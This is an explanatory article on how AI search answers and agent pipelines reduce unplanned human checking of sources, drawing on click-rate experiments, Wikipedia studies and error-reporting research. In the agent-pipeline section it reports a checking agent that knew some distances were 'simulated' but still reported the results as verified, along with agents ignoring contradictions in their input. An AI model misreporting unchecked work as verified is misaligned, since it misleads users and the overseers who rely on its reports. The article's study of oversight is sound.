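# Loss of incidental human verification when AI outputs feed other AI systems

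## Unplanned checks and the two ways they disappear

Incidental verification is a check on a claim that happens as a by-product of a person reading or using a source for another purpose. For example, someone opens a web page to get an answer and notices that the page is out of date, or that it does not support what somebody else said about it. For most of the web's history, people who wanted an answer usually had to open a page, so these checks happened without anyone planning them. Generative AI has changed this in two ways. Search engines and chatbots now write an answer from several pages, and many readers don't go on to open the pages themselves. AI systems also pass their output directly to other AI systems, so nobody reads intermediate text that a person would once have read. Researchers disagree about how much people ever caught this way, and about whether deliberate checks can replace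 incidental ones.

### A cost figure from the wrong year

Suppose an analyst needs Boeing's revenue for 2022. She already has the company's costs for that year, $70.1 billion, from a colleague's slide. To find the revenue, she opens the annual results that Boeing (2024) published in January 2024, which show 2023 and 2022 side by side. Total costs and expenses are $70,070 million for 2023 and $63,078 million for 2022, so her colleague copied the number from the wrong column. She corrects the slide. The check took a few seconds, and nobody had asked her to make it.

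Boeing's revenue in 2022 was $66,608 million, so using the wrong costs turns a surplus of about $3.5 billion into a shortfall of almost exactly the same size. The shortfall looks plausible because Boeing did report an operating loss of about $3.5 billion for 2022, after administrative and research spending. The error is visible only in the column heading, and a reader who half remembered the operating loss would have found the slide reassuring.

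The same figure could instead reach her through an AI summary. She types a question into a search engine and gets a sentence that puts Boeing's 2022 costs at $70.1 billion, with a link to the results. The number is in the linked document, but she already has an answer, so she doesn't open the document and never sees the column headings.

In the last version, she asks an AI agent for a report. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools or other AI systems. One agent pulls figures from company filings and writes notes, including "Boeing, total costs, $70.1 billion." Another agent calculates margins from the notes, and a third turns the margins into prose. The report the analyst reads may omit the cost figure and contain only a statement that Boeing spent more than it earned.

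The Boeing figures are real but the mix-up is invented, though agents do make errors of this kind. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 540 questions about US company filings. One agent, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, took the current portion of Microsoft's long-term debt from a first-quarter report ($7.8 billion) and gave it as the figure for the end of fiscal 2026, which was $9.2 billion. The agents seldom miscopied digits. Depending on the agent, 67.5 to 81.8 percent of the failing claims contained a correctly copied number, or a correct calculation, that belonged to a different company, period, unit or concept from the one in the claim.

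Wrong years are the easiest of these errors to picture, but they are probably not common. In *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model sorted 190 wrong answers from financial agents by cause, though no human validated its labels. It attributed only three to the wrong period and 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. Having the source open would not expose every error. In one case Zhu and colleagues describe, an agent gave the 23.2 million Broadcom shares held by Jennison Associates as the holding of the whole Prudential group, which was 28.5 million. A person glancing at the row would have found the 23.2 million figure there and might well have been satisfied, since the rule for which affiliates count is in the form's instructions.

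### Planned and unplanned checks

Designed verification is a check that someone planned and assigned, such as a review step, an audit or an automatic test. For example, Guan and colleagues built software that checks an agent's numerical claim against the evidence, using fixed rules about sources, periods, units, arithmetic and definitions. It accepts the claim, rejects it, or abstains when the evidence is insufficient. Other schemes assign the work to people. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a procedure for checking AI-produced research results in which a person steps in at four fixed points, for instance to state the claims before the run begins and to review how the tools have interpreted them. In both cases, one can specify who or what does the checking, and when.

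The analyst's glance at the column heading has no entry of its own in the firm's records. Her employer pays for it as part of an hour of "research." When she catches an error this way, she corrects the number and usually leaves no record that it was wrong. A manager charting the process would draw an arrow from "find figures" to "calculate margins," and the chart would look complete without the check. If the firm then has an AI look up the figures instead, its accounts will show the minutes saved but not the checks lost.

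Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that including reviewers in a process diagram does not prove they can still recognize the relevant errors. Checking is a skill, and people maintain it partly through the routine work that automation removes. An analyst who has read a hundred income statements, for example, knows how easily the columns get swapped. Planned checks may therefore depend on unplanned ones more than the diagram suggests.

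Unplanned checks also have no specification, so a person reading for another purpose can notice errors that the designer of an automatic test didn't think of. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* acknowledges a similar limit in its own procedure. If every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the claim will look correct, and the paper expects only a person who knows what the claim was supposed to mean to notice the error.

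### AI search: the closed source

AI search keeps a human reader but gives that reader much less to look at. Google describes the process in its guide for website owners. When a user types a question, a language model generates a set of related searches, which Google calls "query fan-out." For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals." The ordinary ranking system then fetches pages for those searches from Google's index (retrieval). The model writes a single response from those pages (synthesis), and the interface shows it with links to pages that support it (citations). Google uses this method for AI Overviews, the summaries on some results pages, and for AI Mode, a conversational interface that replaces the usual list of results.

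Errors can enter at any of these steps. Retrieval may bring back an outdated page. Synthesis may take a number from the wrong column while still citing the right document, as happened in the Boeing example. The second error is more troublesome because the link makes the answer look well supported.

The links do let readers check the answer. Google's *AI features and your website* presents AI Overviews as a way to get the gist of a complicated topic and as a "jumping off point" for exploring further. *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures* (Ozturkcan, 2026) calls the hyperlink a "distributed mechanism of accountability," since any reader can follow a claim back to an identifiable source. The paper is a conceptual argument without data, and it criticizes only systems that show no prominent sources. An AI Overview with clear links might be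 acceptable by that standard. But the standard is too generous for incidental verification, because a link helps catch errors only if someone opens it.

Traffic data can measure how often people search without clicking on any result, which is called a zero-click search. *Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"*, by the media consultant Katya Gorchinskaya, offers a small anecdote about the habit of not opening sources. She asked an audience of diplomats and media representatives in Warsaw who had ever looked up a fact with generative AI and then acted on it without going to the primary source. Most raised their hands. Because she asked whether they had ever done it, the answers don't show how often they do, but these were people with professional reasons to care about sources.

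Someone who reads only the answer can still judge whether it sounds right, but no longer sees the surrounding material, such as the date at the top of the page, the other column, or the footnote about a change in method. Checking for plausibility would not have helped the analyst, because the wrong costs gave her roughly the loss she might have expected.

### Agent pipelines: the unread text

Agents can remove the human reader of the source altogether. In the usual design, described in *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a user supplies a goal, a language model turns it into a plan, and an "action layer" carries out the plan through software tools, files and outside services. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) observes that although people built the web for human readers, such a system can answer a research question or book a flight without the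 user visiting any of the web pages involved.

Developers often connect several agents in a pipeline, where each agent works on the previous one's output. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input. Some developers use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for programmers, uses it for cases where a specialist agent takes over the conversation, but not for cases where a main agent calls a specialist as a tool, such as a summarizer that returns a summary of a text. Both are handoffs in the broader sense. If the main agent has only the summary to work from, it can't use anything the summarizer left out.

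Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline that shows the mechanism in its simplest form. Its four agents are a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. Each receives only the previous agent's text, with no source documents and no provenance (a record of where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way). Their leading example uses the same Boeing costs. At the first stage, $71.2 billion replaces the true $63.1 billion. The analyst agent computes an 8.3 percent rise from the wrong figure. The writer agent calls the rise "significant cost headwinds" and attributes it to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer agent, which can check the text only for internal consistency, approves it. A person reading the final report would have to trace the explanation back to the percentage, and the percentage back to the dollar figure, before they could compare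 anything with a filing. Singh and Pawar also measured how often planted errors get through.

Many pipelines do contain checks, however, and OpenAI notes that a handoff can carry structured metadata or a filtered history. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined automated workflows on n8n, a platform for connecting software services, and found that model outputs frequently go on to outside services automatically. One invoice-processing workflow repaired malformed data, looked for duplicates, matched entries against a database and sent some cases to a person. These precautions are sensible, but they mainly catch malformed, inconsistent or ambiguous output, so a neatly formatted invoice with the wrong amount might pass. The study analyzed the workflow files but did not observe them running, so it shows where errors could slip through but not how many do.

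The evidence so far that agents could do this noticing themselves is discouraging, even though they process far more text than any analyst. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined the records of failed agent runs and found that in 68 of them, or 72 percent, something in the record contradicted the mistake before its effects became visible. Agents acted on the contradiction in seven of these runs. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A sample of failures leaves out every run in which an agent noticed a problem and recovered, so these figures cannot give a general rate of noticing. They do show that agents don't always use the evidence in their input.

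People can often open the logs afterwards. In a user study, *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants who cross-checked an agent's output against a record of its steps judged the work correctly in 11 of 13 sessions, compared with 4 of 8 for those who looked at both but treated them as separate sources. The numbers are small, and the results in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) were less encouraging. Participants missed small but important errors when given a long list of the agent's steps, and a redesigned display made them faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. Checking logs is also designed verification, because somebody has to decide that they are worth opening. Designed verification is common for final outputs. In a survey reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74 percent relied on people to validate outputs, but a person who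 approves the final output may not have seen the notes it came from.

The two kinds of loss therefore call for different repairs. A reader of an AI search answer can choose to restore the missing check with one click. A pipeline has no reader, so a developer has to build the check in. Passi and Singh argue that oversight of agents requires "deliberate points of friction" at which people can inspect and halt the work. Opening a web page was an unplanned form of this friction.

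### Three measurements of harm

Claims about harm in this area tend to run together three quantities: how many people visit sources, how often anyone checks an answer, and how long errors last or how far they spread. A little arithmetic keeps them apart. Suppose *N* people meet a wrong claim. A share *v* of them opens the source, a share *d* of those visitors notices the error, and a share *r* of those who notice tells someone who can correct it. If the readers act independently, the chance that at least one of them gets the claim corrected is

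1 − (1 − *vdr*)^*N*

In a hypothetical case, a page has 5,000 readers, and each has a one in a thousand chance of opening the source, noticing the error and reporting it. The chance of a correction is then about 99 percent, even though almost every reader does nothing. If visits fall by nine tenths and nothing else changes, the chance drops to about 39 percent. A note that passes only between agents has no human readers (*N* = 0), so the chance is zero, however careful people are elsewhere.

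Visits are the easiest of the three to count. Websites log referrals, the visits that arrive through a link on another service, so a fall in *v* shows up quickly, but these logs don't measure *d*. If the people who stopped clicking were those who never read closely, the remaining visitors will be more attentive on average, so *d* will rise as *v* falls and few checks will be lost. If the careful readers left too, the share of checks lost will be at least as large as the share of visits lost.

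Measuring checks per answer requires watching people at work or running an experiment in which some of the answers are wrong. The measure includes errors that people catch but don't report. The analyst who fixed her own slide and told nobody protected her own work, although the next person to use her colleague's copy would still get the wrong year.

To learn whether errors last longer or spread further, a researcher has to trace particular errors from origin to correction and compare them with similar earlier errors. This comes closest to measuring the harm, but any change is also the hardest to attribute to lost checks. AI answers might contain fewer errors to begin with, or designed checks might catch more of them, and either could hide the effect. Errors might also spread further because machines copy text faster, even if people read as carefully as before. If visits fell sharply but errors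 lasted no longer than before, the most likely explanation would be that the lost visits had caught few errors.

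## What people checked when they opened a source

How many errors readers catch when they open a source depends on what they check. They might compare the page with what somebody said about it, glance at the date, or wonder who runs the site. Research from before AI answers became common suggests that people made most of these checks rarely, and that a few people were far better at them than everyone else.

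### Whether the page says what is claimed

The simplest check compares a claim with the source behind it. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, complained that a group called the American College of Pediatricians had "pulled language out of context" from one of his books to support its ideology. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), a study of how people judge websites, quotes his complaint. Readers could have seen the problem by opening the book at the right passage, but not from the group's account alone.

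Wikipedia is a good place to measure how often people follow a claim back to its source, because most of the numbered references in its articles link to the source. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) logged how readers of the English edition used references over four weeks in spring 2019, excluding editors and bots. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29 percent of page views, with rates of 0.56 percent on desktop computers and 0.13 percent on mobile devices. Articles cited 24 million different web addresses, and nobody clicked on 93 percent of them during that time. Because Wikipedia is so big, the total was still more than 14 million clicks in a month, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), an overview of research on Wikipedia's readers.

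The logs don't record why people clicked, but readers seem to have been curious more than doubtful. Short articles had more than twice the click rate of long ones on similar topics (0.68 against 0.27 percent), and references about deaths, marriages and family members were especially popular. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that readers go to the sources when the article doesn't give enough information. The motive hardly matters for incidental verification, because a reader who opens an obituary to find out about a marriage may still notice that Wikipedia has the wrong year of death.

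Before AI summaries, people usually clicked on a search result because they had to open the page to get the answer. A Wikipedia reader already has an answer, and very few open the sources. Someone reading an AI answer with links underneath is in much the same position, so the old click rate for search results was never a good guide to how often people would open those links.

On social media, people often shared links without opening them. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), a study of more than 35 million public Facebook posts by S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State and colleagues, found that about 75 percent of shares came from people who had not clicked on the link. According to Penn State, the links included 2,969 that Meta's outside fact-checkers had identified as false, and users shared those more than 41 million times without clicking. Sharing without clicking was more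 common when the content matched the user's politics.

### Date, scope and caveats

In 2010 the *Washington Post* reported that a fourth-grade textbook, *Our Virginia: Past and Present*, described thousands of African Americans fighting for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. Wineburg and McGrew point out that the only Confederate document on drafting Black soldiers dates from seventeen days before Lee's surrender in April 1865. Jackson had died in May 1863. Anyone who opened that document for any reason and knew when Jackson died would have seen that it couldn't support the claim.

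Scope is harder to check at a glance, as the Facebook study shows. NJIT's news item about the research, *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, answers its title question with "Only one in four." The paper's abstract makes a narrower claim about the proportion of shares made without a click. That figure doesn't show how many users read what they share, because a small number of people may do much of the sharing, and someone who didn't click might have read the article on the newspaper's own site. The analysis also covered only links with more than 100 shares. The narrower wording appears in the abstract's second or third sentence, but a reader who stopped at the news item would probably repeat the looser version.

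Piccardi and colleagues offer some evidence on how often people make the easiest version of this check. On a desktop computer, a Wikipedia reader can hover over a footnote number to see the source's title, publisher and year without leaving the article. Readers hovered for more than a second in only 1.4 percent of page views. That is still two and a half times the desktop click rate, so making the check easier probably helps.

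### Who published it

Wineburg and McGrew compared ten professional fact checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford first-year students. Participants thought aloud as they looked at live websites, and they could open any other page. In one task they had up to ten minutes to judge two articles about bullying. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, the group that Collins had complained about. The College broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has perhaps 200 to 500 members.

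Every fact checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians couldn't decide between the two, and 60 percent of the students preferred the College. The students liked its official-sounding name, its bullet points and its lack of advertisements. The College's article ended with ten references, including an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs. Seven historians remarked on these references, mostly as a sign that they could trust the article.

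The fact checkers spent an average of about half a minute on the College's page before going elsewhere to find out who was behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, as opposed to reading down the page. The historians took almost three times as long to leave, and two never did. Most of the historians learned almost nothing about either organization's agenda. One fact checker worked out in less than two minutes, including a visit to Wikipedia, that the article's advice against singling out any group was aimed at programs for gay students.

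A second task used minimumwage.com, a site that argues against raising the minimum wage. It belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which presents itself as a nonpartisan research organization but was created by Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. All ten fact checkers traced the site to the firm. So did six historians and 40 percent of the students, many of them only after the researchers told them that somebody else was paying for the site. Before that hint, four out of five students had spent no time looking into who was behind it. In a similar task that Wineburg described to Education Week (2021), 92 percent of students never discovered that Exxon funded the group behind a website that rejects the scientific consensus on climate change.

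These results suggest that opening a source is not a safeguard in itself. Careful reading of the College's page mostly made people trust it more. Everyone in the study also knew they were supposed to judge reliability, so someone who opened the page just to learn about bullying would presumably have done worse. An AI answer that included who runs a site would help readers judge the site's reliability more than most of these participants' own reading did.

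### Whether other results disagree

Search results can show a reader that sources disagree, sometimes before she opens any of them. One of the fact checkers searched for the Employment Policies Institute, skipped the first four results and chose one that described it as a front group. From there she reached a radio story in which a *New York Times* reporter described visiting the institute and seeing no sign that it had an office. She had found none of this on the institute's own "About" page.

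But a list of results only helps if it includes independent sources. A historian who tried the same approach typed the site's name without quotation marks and got a full page of results from the organization she was investigating. She tried once more, then went back to reading the site. Many people don't compare results at all. Wineburg and McGrew describe earlier research in which more than a hundred college students searched the web under observation and largely judged a page's credibility by how high Google ranked it.

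AI search most directly removes the chance to compare sources. Ozturkcan imagines a student looking up a health condition. She would once have seen a list of articles by doctors, medical associations and science writers, but now she sees a single summary. She will learn that two of the pages behind it disagree only if the summary includes the disagreement or she opens both pages.

### Whether the whole thing is absurd

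Readers can spot some errors without comparing the page with anything, because it is obviously silly. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, tested how well people recognize hoax Wikipedia articles, which are entirely about people, places or things that don't exist. They paired 64 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and drawn regular readers with real articles of similar length and appearance. Paid raters looked at each pair and tried to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links.

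The raters were right 66 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They nearly always spotted "Burger King Stunners" and usually spotted the "Breast Touching Festival of China." They mistook a dull hoax about a Malaysian television channel, "TV5 (Malaysia)," for a real article two times in three. They also suspected some real subjects, including a potato chip company and a radio station in the Philippines. They generally distrusted short articles with few links, although the hoaxes tended to be longer than the real articles.

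A computer program did much better, at 86 percent, because it could use information the raters didn't have, such as the author's editing history and whether other articles had mentioned the subject before. When Kumar and colleagues restricted the program to the article's appearance, it scored 47 percent. People beat the restricted program, so a sense of the absurd does help, but mostly with false articles that are absurd. The raters also had an advantage over ordinary readers because they knew that one article in every pair was false.

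### Whether the reader tells anyone

A reader who notices an error helps others only if she tells someone who can correct it, and the best evidence on how often that happens comes from newspapers. Researchers send a published story to one of its sources and ask them to mark the mistakes. In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012), sources found factual errors in 48 percent of the American stories they reviewed and 60 percent of the Swiss ones. Most of the errors were fairly minor. American sources rated the errors they found 2.8 on average, on a scale where 7 is a major error.

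Only about one in ten sources who had identified an error told the newspaper, according to an essay in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* by Scott Maier, the journalism professor who ran the American study. Many of the others thought the error was too small to bother with or that a correction would do little good, and some worried about reprisals. These sources knew the story firsthand and were often quoted in it, so they had much more reason to write in than an ordinary reader does.

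Telling the newspaper about an error rarely got it corrected either. Maier (2009) reports in *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting* that ten daily newspapers failed to correct 97 percent of the factual errors people reported to them. Across his whole survey, according to Slate, sources found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the papers ran corrections for 23 of those stories. Correction should be easier on Wikipedia, where readers can often fix mistakes themselves, provided that enough people still visit.

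### The chance that somebody reports an error

The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *vdr*)^*N*, gives the chance that at least one of *N* readers opens the source (*v*), notices the error (*d*) and reports it (*r*), if the readers act independently.

The table below uses invented values of 5 percent for *d* and 1 percent for *r*. The shares of people who open the source are illustrative too.

| People who meet the claim | 60% open the source | 40% open it | 1% open it |
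|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 86% | 5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 39% |

The invented values are loosely consistent with the newspaper evidence. Porlezza and colleagues cite a 1999 survey in which nearly a quarter of American respondents said they saw factual errors in their newspaper at least once a week, not counting spelling and grammar. Someone who read ten stories a day, about half of them with a mistake, would see roughly 35 flawed stories a week, so noticing one would be a rate of about 3 percent. The invented rate for reporting errors, 1 percent, is a tenth of the rate among news sources, who had far more reason to complain.

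Even if far fewer readers open the source, an error in a widely read claim is still likely to be reported. With 10,000 readers, the expected number of reports is three when 60 percent open the source and two when 40 percent do. Either is usually enough, because a single report is sufficient. When only 1 percent open it, the expected number is 0.05, so the error will probably go unreported. A claim with 500 readers probably wouldn't have drawn a report even when most people clicked. Low readership is also normal. Among Wikipedia hoaxes that lasted at least a week, the median had three views a day, and at that rate a page takes about nine years to reach 10,000 views.

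This is reassuring for any one popular claim, but less so for the web as a whole. If 1,000 obscure false claims have 500 readers each, and the share of readers who open the source falls from 60 to 40 percent, the number of claims that draw at least one report falls from about 139 to 95. If the same half a million readers were spread over 50 popular claims, it would fall only from about 48 to 43. Each obscure claim was unlikely to be reported even before the drop, but there are so many of them that they would make up most of the claims that go unreported because of it.

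Popular errors would also last longer. The first report comes after an average of 1/*vdr* readers, which is about 3,300 people when 60 percent open the source and 5,000 when 40 percent do. The error still gets reported in most cases, but about 50 percent more people have read it by then. When only 1 percent open the source, the average is 200,000 readers.

On these assumptions, Wikipedia's references would do very little to get errors reported. If 0.29 percent of readers open a source, an error needs about two million readers to have a 95 percent chance of being reported. Even that number is too low, because Piccardi and colleagues counted a click on any reference in the article, and most articles have several. The estimate applies only to errors that readers can't see without opening the source. Someone who knows the subject can catch others in the article itself.

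### Where the model goes wrong

Some errors are harder to notice than others, but the model treats them all alike. In the American newspapers, the most common factual error was a misquotation, which often only the speaker could have recognized. Suppose that half of all errors are invisible to ordinary readers and that 10 percent of those who open the source notice the other half. The average is still 5 percent, but with 10,000 readers and 60 percent opening the source, the chance of a report drops from 95 percent to about 50 percent. That chance barely changes when the share opening the source falls to 40 percent, because the visible errors are still nearly always reported and the invisible ones never are.

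The Wikipedia hoaxes seem to fit this pattern better than the simple model. Kumar and colleagues studied 21,218 hoaxes that editors eventually found and deleted. Experienced users review new articles soon after they appear, which Wikipedia calls patrol, and 90 percent of the hoaxes got a warning label within an hour of that review. Wikipedia's reputation for catching hoaxes quickly therefore comes mostly from designed verification. The easy hoaxes were caught early, and the harder ones that remained were caught slowly. Only 8 percent of hoaxes lasted a day, but those had a 90 percent chance of lasting another day and a 50 percent chance of lasting another month. If the daily chance had stayed at 90 percent, only about 4 percent of them would have lasted the month.

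Differences in traffic explain some of this, since a page with few visitors gives people few chances to notice a hoax. But hoaxes with more daily views tended to be removed only slightly sooner (the correlation was −0.23), and 24 hoaxes collected more than 10,000 views each. Kumar and colleagues also reject the idea that editors caught hoaxes after a constant expected number of views, because longer-lived hoaxes had more views in total. That argument is weaker than it looks. Even if every view carried the same chance of discovery, some hoaxes would by luck last longer and so collect more views. The way the odds changed with age is better evidence. Detection was probably somewhat worse than the records suggest, because they leave out hoaxes that nobody had found. The researchers' own program found one, about a popcorn entrepreneur called Steve Moertel, that had been on Wikipedia for almost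 seven years.

People don't act independently, either. They tend to miss the same things for the same reasons. If a reassuring logo misleads one student, it will probably mislead the next. Sundar also suggests that people who share a link without clicking may feel that others in their network have already vetted it. If so, a large audience makes each member less careful, and 10,000 readers offer less protection than the formula implies.

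If only 3 percent of error reports lead to a correction, as at Maier's newspapers, a false claim with 10,000 readers is as likely to be corrected as one with 300 readers and an editor who always responds. Its chance of correction is about 9 percent if 60 percent of readers open the source, and about 6 percent if 40 percent do. A large readership no longer makes up for the loss of clicks, because hardly any error would have drawn more reports than it needed to be corrected.

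The most important assumption for AI search is that people who stop clicking were as likely to notice errors as those who continue. Suppose 60 of 100 readers open the source. Five of those 60 know the subject and would notice the error 60 percent of the time, while the other 55 would never notice it. On average, 5 percent of the people who open the source notice the error, as in the table. If 20 of the 60 then stop opening it, the chance that someone catches the error stays the same if all five knowledgeable readers are among the 40 who remain, but falls to zero if all five are among those who left.

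Two of the ten historians and one of the 25 students behaved roughly like fact checkers, and people with that habit would presumably keep checking the sources behind AI answers. But incidental verification mostly depends on people who aren't looking for errors. The analyst who caught the wrong Boeing figure opened the results because she needed a number, and she noticed the mistake because she knew how to read an income statement. Similarly, Wineburg and McGrew mention an experiment with a car enthusiasts' forum in which people who knew more about cars were better at finding errors in Wikipedia. Expertise of that kind doesn't make anyone more likely to open a source. An expert who wants one number will often take it from the AI answer like everybody else, even though she would have been the reader most likely to notice an error in the source.

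## How many visits to sources have been lost

In a randomized experiment on desktop computers in early 2026, Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites by about 40 percent on the searches where they appeared. Studies with weaker designs cover more people and longer periods. Their estimates of the loss range from 5 to 58 percent, partly because they count different things.

### An experiment that hid the AI Overviews

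*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. More than 95 percent of the people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure, so few of them can have guessed what the researchers were testing.

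The main comparison covers searches for which Google produced an AI Overview. People who saw the Overview made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, not counting ads. People whose extension hid it made 0.61, so the Overviews reduced clicks by 38 percent. On searches with no Overview, the extension had nothing to hide, and the two groups clicked at about the same rate (0.63 and 0.66, a difference that could easily be chance).

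These numbers have held up well so far. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), revised in June, reports a 39.8 percent fall in clicks and 34.5 percent more zero-click searches. On Seufert's podcast, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen said that they swapped the two groups after the first two weeks, and that hiding the Overviews led to more clicks again. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, cites a second randomized experiment, by Wang and colleagues, that also found a fall of about 40 percent. Agarwal and Sen (2026) listed clicks as the first outcome in their preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. They got fewer than the 1,500 participants they had hoped for, but they estimated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points.

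For incidental verification, the share of searches in which someone opens a page matters more than the number of clicks. That share was 46 percent with the Overviews hidden and 28 percent with them visible. In the earlier detection model, with 10,000 readers and the same invented rates for noticing and reporting, this drop would lower the chance that someone reports the error from 90 to 75 percent. Even 75 percent is an overestimate, because it assumes that everyone who clicks opens the page that would expose the error.

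In both groups, people who clicked at all opened about 1.3 or 1.4 pages per search. The Overviews seem mainly to stop people from opening any page, and those who still click compare sources about as much as before.

The effect also depends on where the Overview appears. It was at the top of the page more than 80 percent of the time, and in those searches people made 0.32 clicks per search with it and 0.60 without it. An Overview lower on the page made no difference to clicks. But Google chooses the position, so searches with a lower Overview may differ in other ways, and moving every Overview down the page might not restore all the lost clicks.

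The loss falls mostly on searches for information. According to the trade publication PPC Land, these made up 71 percent of the searches in the revised paper, and hiding the Overview added 0.26 clicks per informational search that would otherwise have shown one. Searches for a particular website or for something to buy showed no clear effect, although there were fewer of them to study. This is bad for incidental verification because people looking for facts are the most likely to come across a wrong one.

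The 40 percent figure applies only to searches with an Overview, about 42 percent of the total. People clicked normally on the rest and searched about as often in both groups, so the loss across all their searches works out to about 16 percent.

### What the experiment leaves out

Participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, with or without Overviews. Agarwal told Seufert that a survey at the end of two weeks might miss small gains in convenience. It would also miss checks that people no longer make, because someone who accepts a wrong figure and never finds out has no reason to rate the search lower.

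The AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google with Overviews. This comparison is much less reliable, because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or installed another extension to get around it. Those who stayed rated their searches roughly a point lower on each rating question, and those who left probably liked AI Mode even less. The researchers also counted each conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, so people probably made fewer than 0.36 clicks per question. The researchers treat these results as exploratory.

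The experiment did not cover phones, which account for about two thirds of searches. On a phone, an Overview may show no sources until the user taps "Show more," so people may be even less likely to open them. The experiment also does not count people who now ask a chatbot some questions instead of using Google.

### Wikipedia before and after the launch

Google gave AI Overviews to all its US users in May 2024 but didn't begin the default rollout in the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay to estimate the effect on Wikipedia's traffic. About 40 percent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, while the German and French editions have mostly European readers. The researchers compared how visits from search engines to the English and German versions of about half a million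 articles changed between December 2023 and December 2024, and did the same for English and French.

English articles in the German comparison averaged 4,222 search visits a month before the Overviews launched and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7 percent. Traffic to the German versions fell by 10.8 percent, although most of their readers had no Overviews. If English traffic would otherwise have fallen by the same proportion, the Overviews reduced it by 5.45 percent (0.8430 ÷ 0.8916 = 0.9455). Attributing the whole English fall to the Overviews would overstate their effect nearly threefold. The French comparison gives a reduction of 4.82 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

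The size of the estimate depends heavily on which language editions are compared. As an extra check, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English with Japanese and found a fall of 16.53 percent, about three times their main estimate. They give this result less weight because the Japanese edition has a very different audience and because the comparison had to stop before August 2024, when Google brought Overviews to Japan.

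They also explain why they chose a model that tracks total visits. A common alternative, a regression on the logarithm of traffic, gives a 10 percent fall on an obscure article the same weight as a 10 percent fall on a very popular one. It describes the change in a typical article's traffic, but it can be a poor guide to how many visits Wikipedia lost. When one group is much larger than the other, as English is here, it can even get the direction of the total effect wrong.

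The lower estimate is also uncertain. It assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without Overviews, but the two had already drifted apart slightly before the launch. The result holds if the later drift was up to 40 percent as large as the biggest earlier one (35 percent for French), but drift as large as before might explain the whole effect. ChatGPT was also spreading during these months, and if Americans adopted it faster than Germans did, it caused some of the loss.

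A 5 percent loss on Wikipedia is compatible with a 40 percent loss in the experiment, because most visits to English Wikipedia didn't come from a search with an Overview. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits would have fallen by about 13 percent. Overviews would cause a drop of that size if they appeared on a third of those readers' searches and cut clicks on those searches by 40 percent. A third is high for 2024, but people mostly use Wikipedia to look things up, and searches of that kind trigger Overviews most often. Google also launched Overviews in other countries during the year, so some of the loss may have come from readers there.

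### What browsing records add

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. These adults clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to a results page with an AI summary, and in 15 percent of visits to a page without one. They clicked on a source in the summary in 1 percent of visits. They stopped browsing after 26 percent of visits to a page with a summary, compared with 16 percent of visits to a page without one.

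Pew didn't assign the summaries at random, and Google shows them for particular kinds of search. Someone who asks when a war ended may need only a date and might not have clicked anyway. A later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), accounted for the length and form of each search and how often each person usually clicks. The gap remained, though the paper makes no claim about cause.

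The experiment offers another way to test Pew's method. People in Agarwal and Sen's ordinary Google group made 0.38 clicks per search when an Overview appeared and 0.63 when none did, or 40 percent fewer. The randomized comparison gave 38 percent, so a simple comparison like Pew's would have come very close to the right answer, at least for that group.

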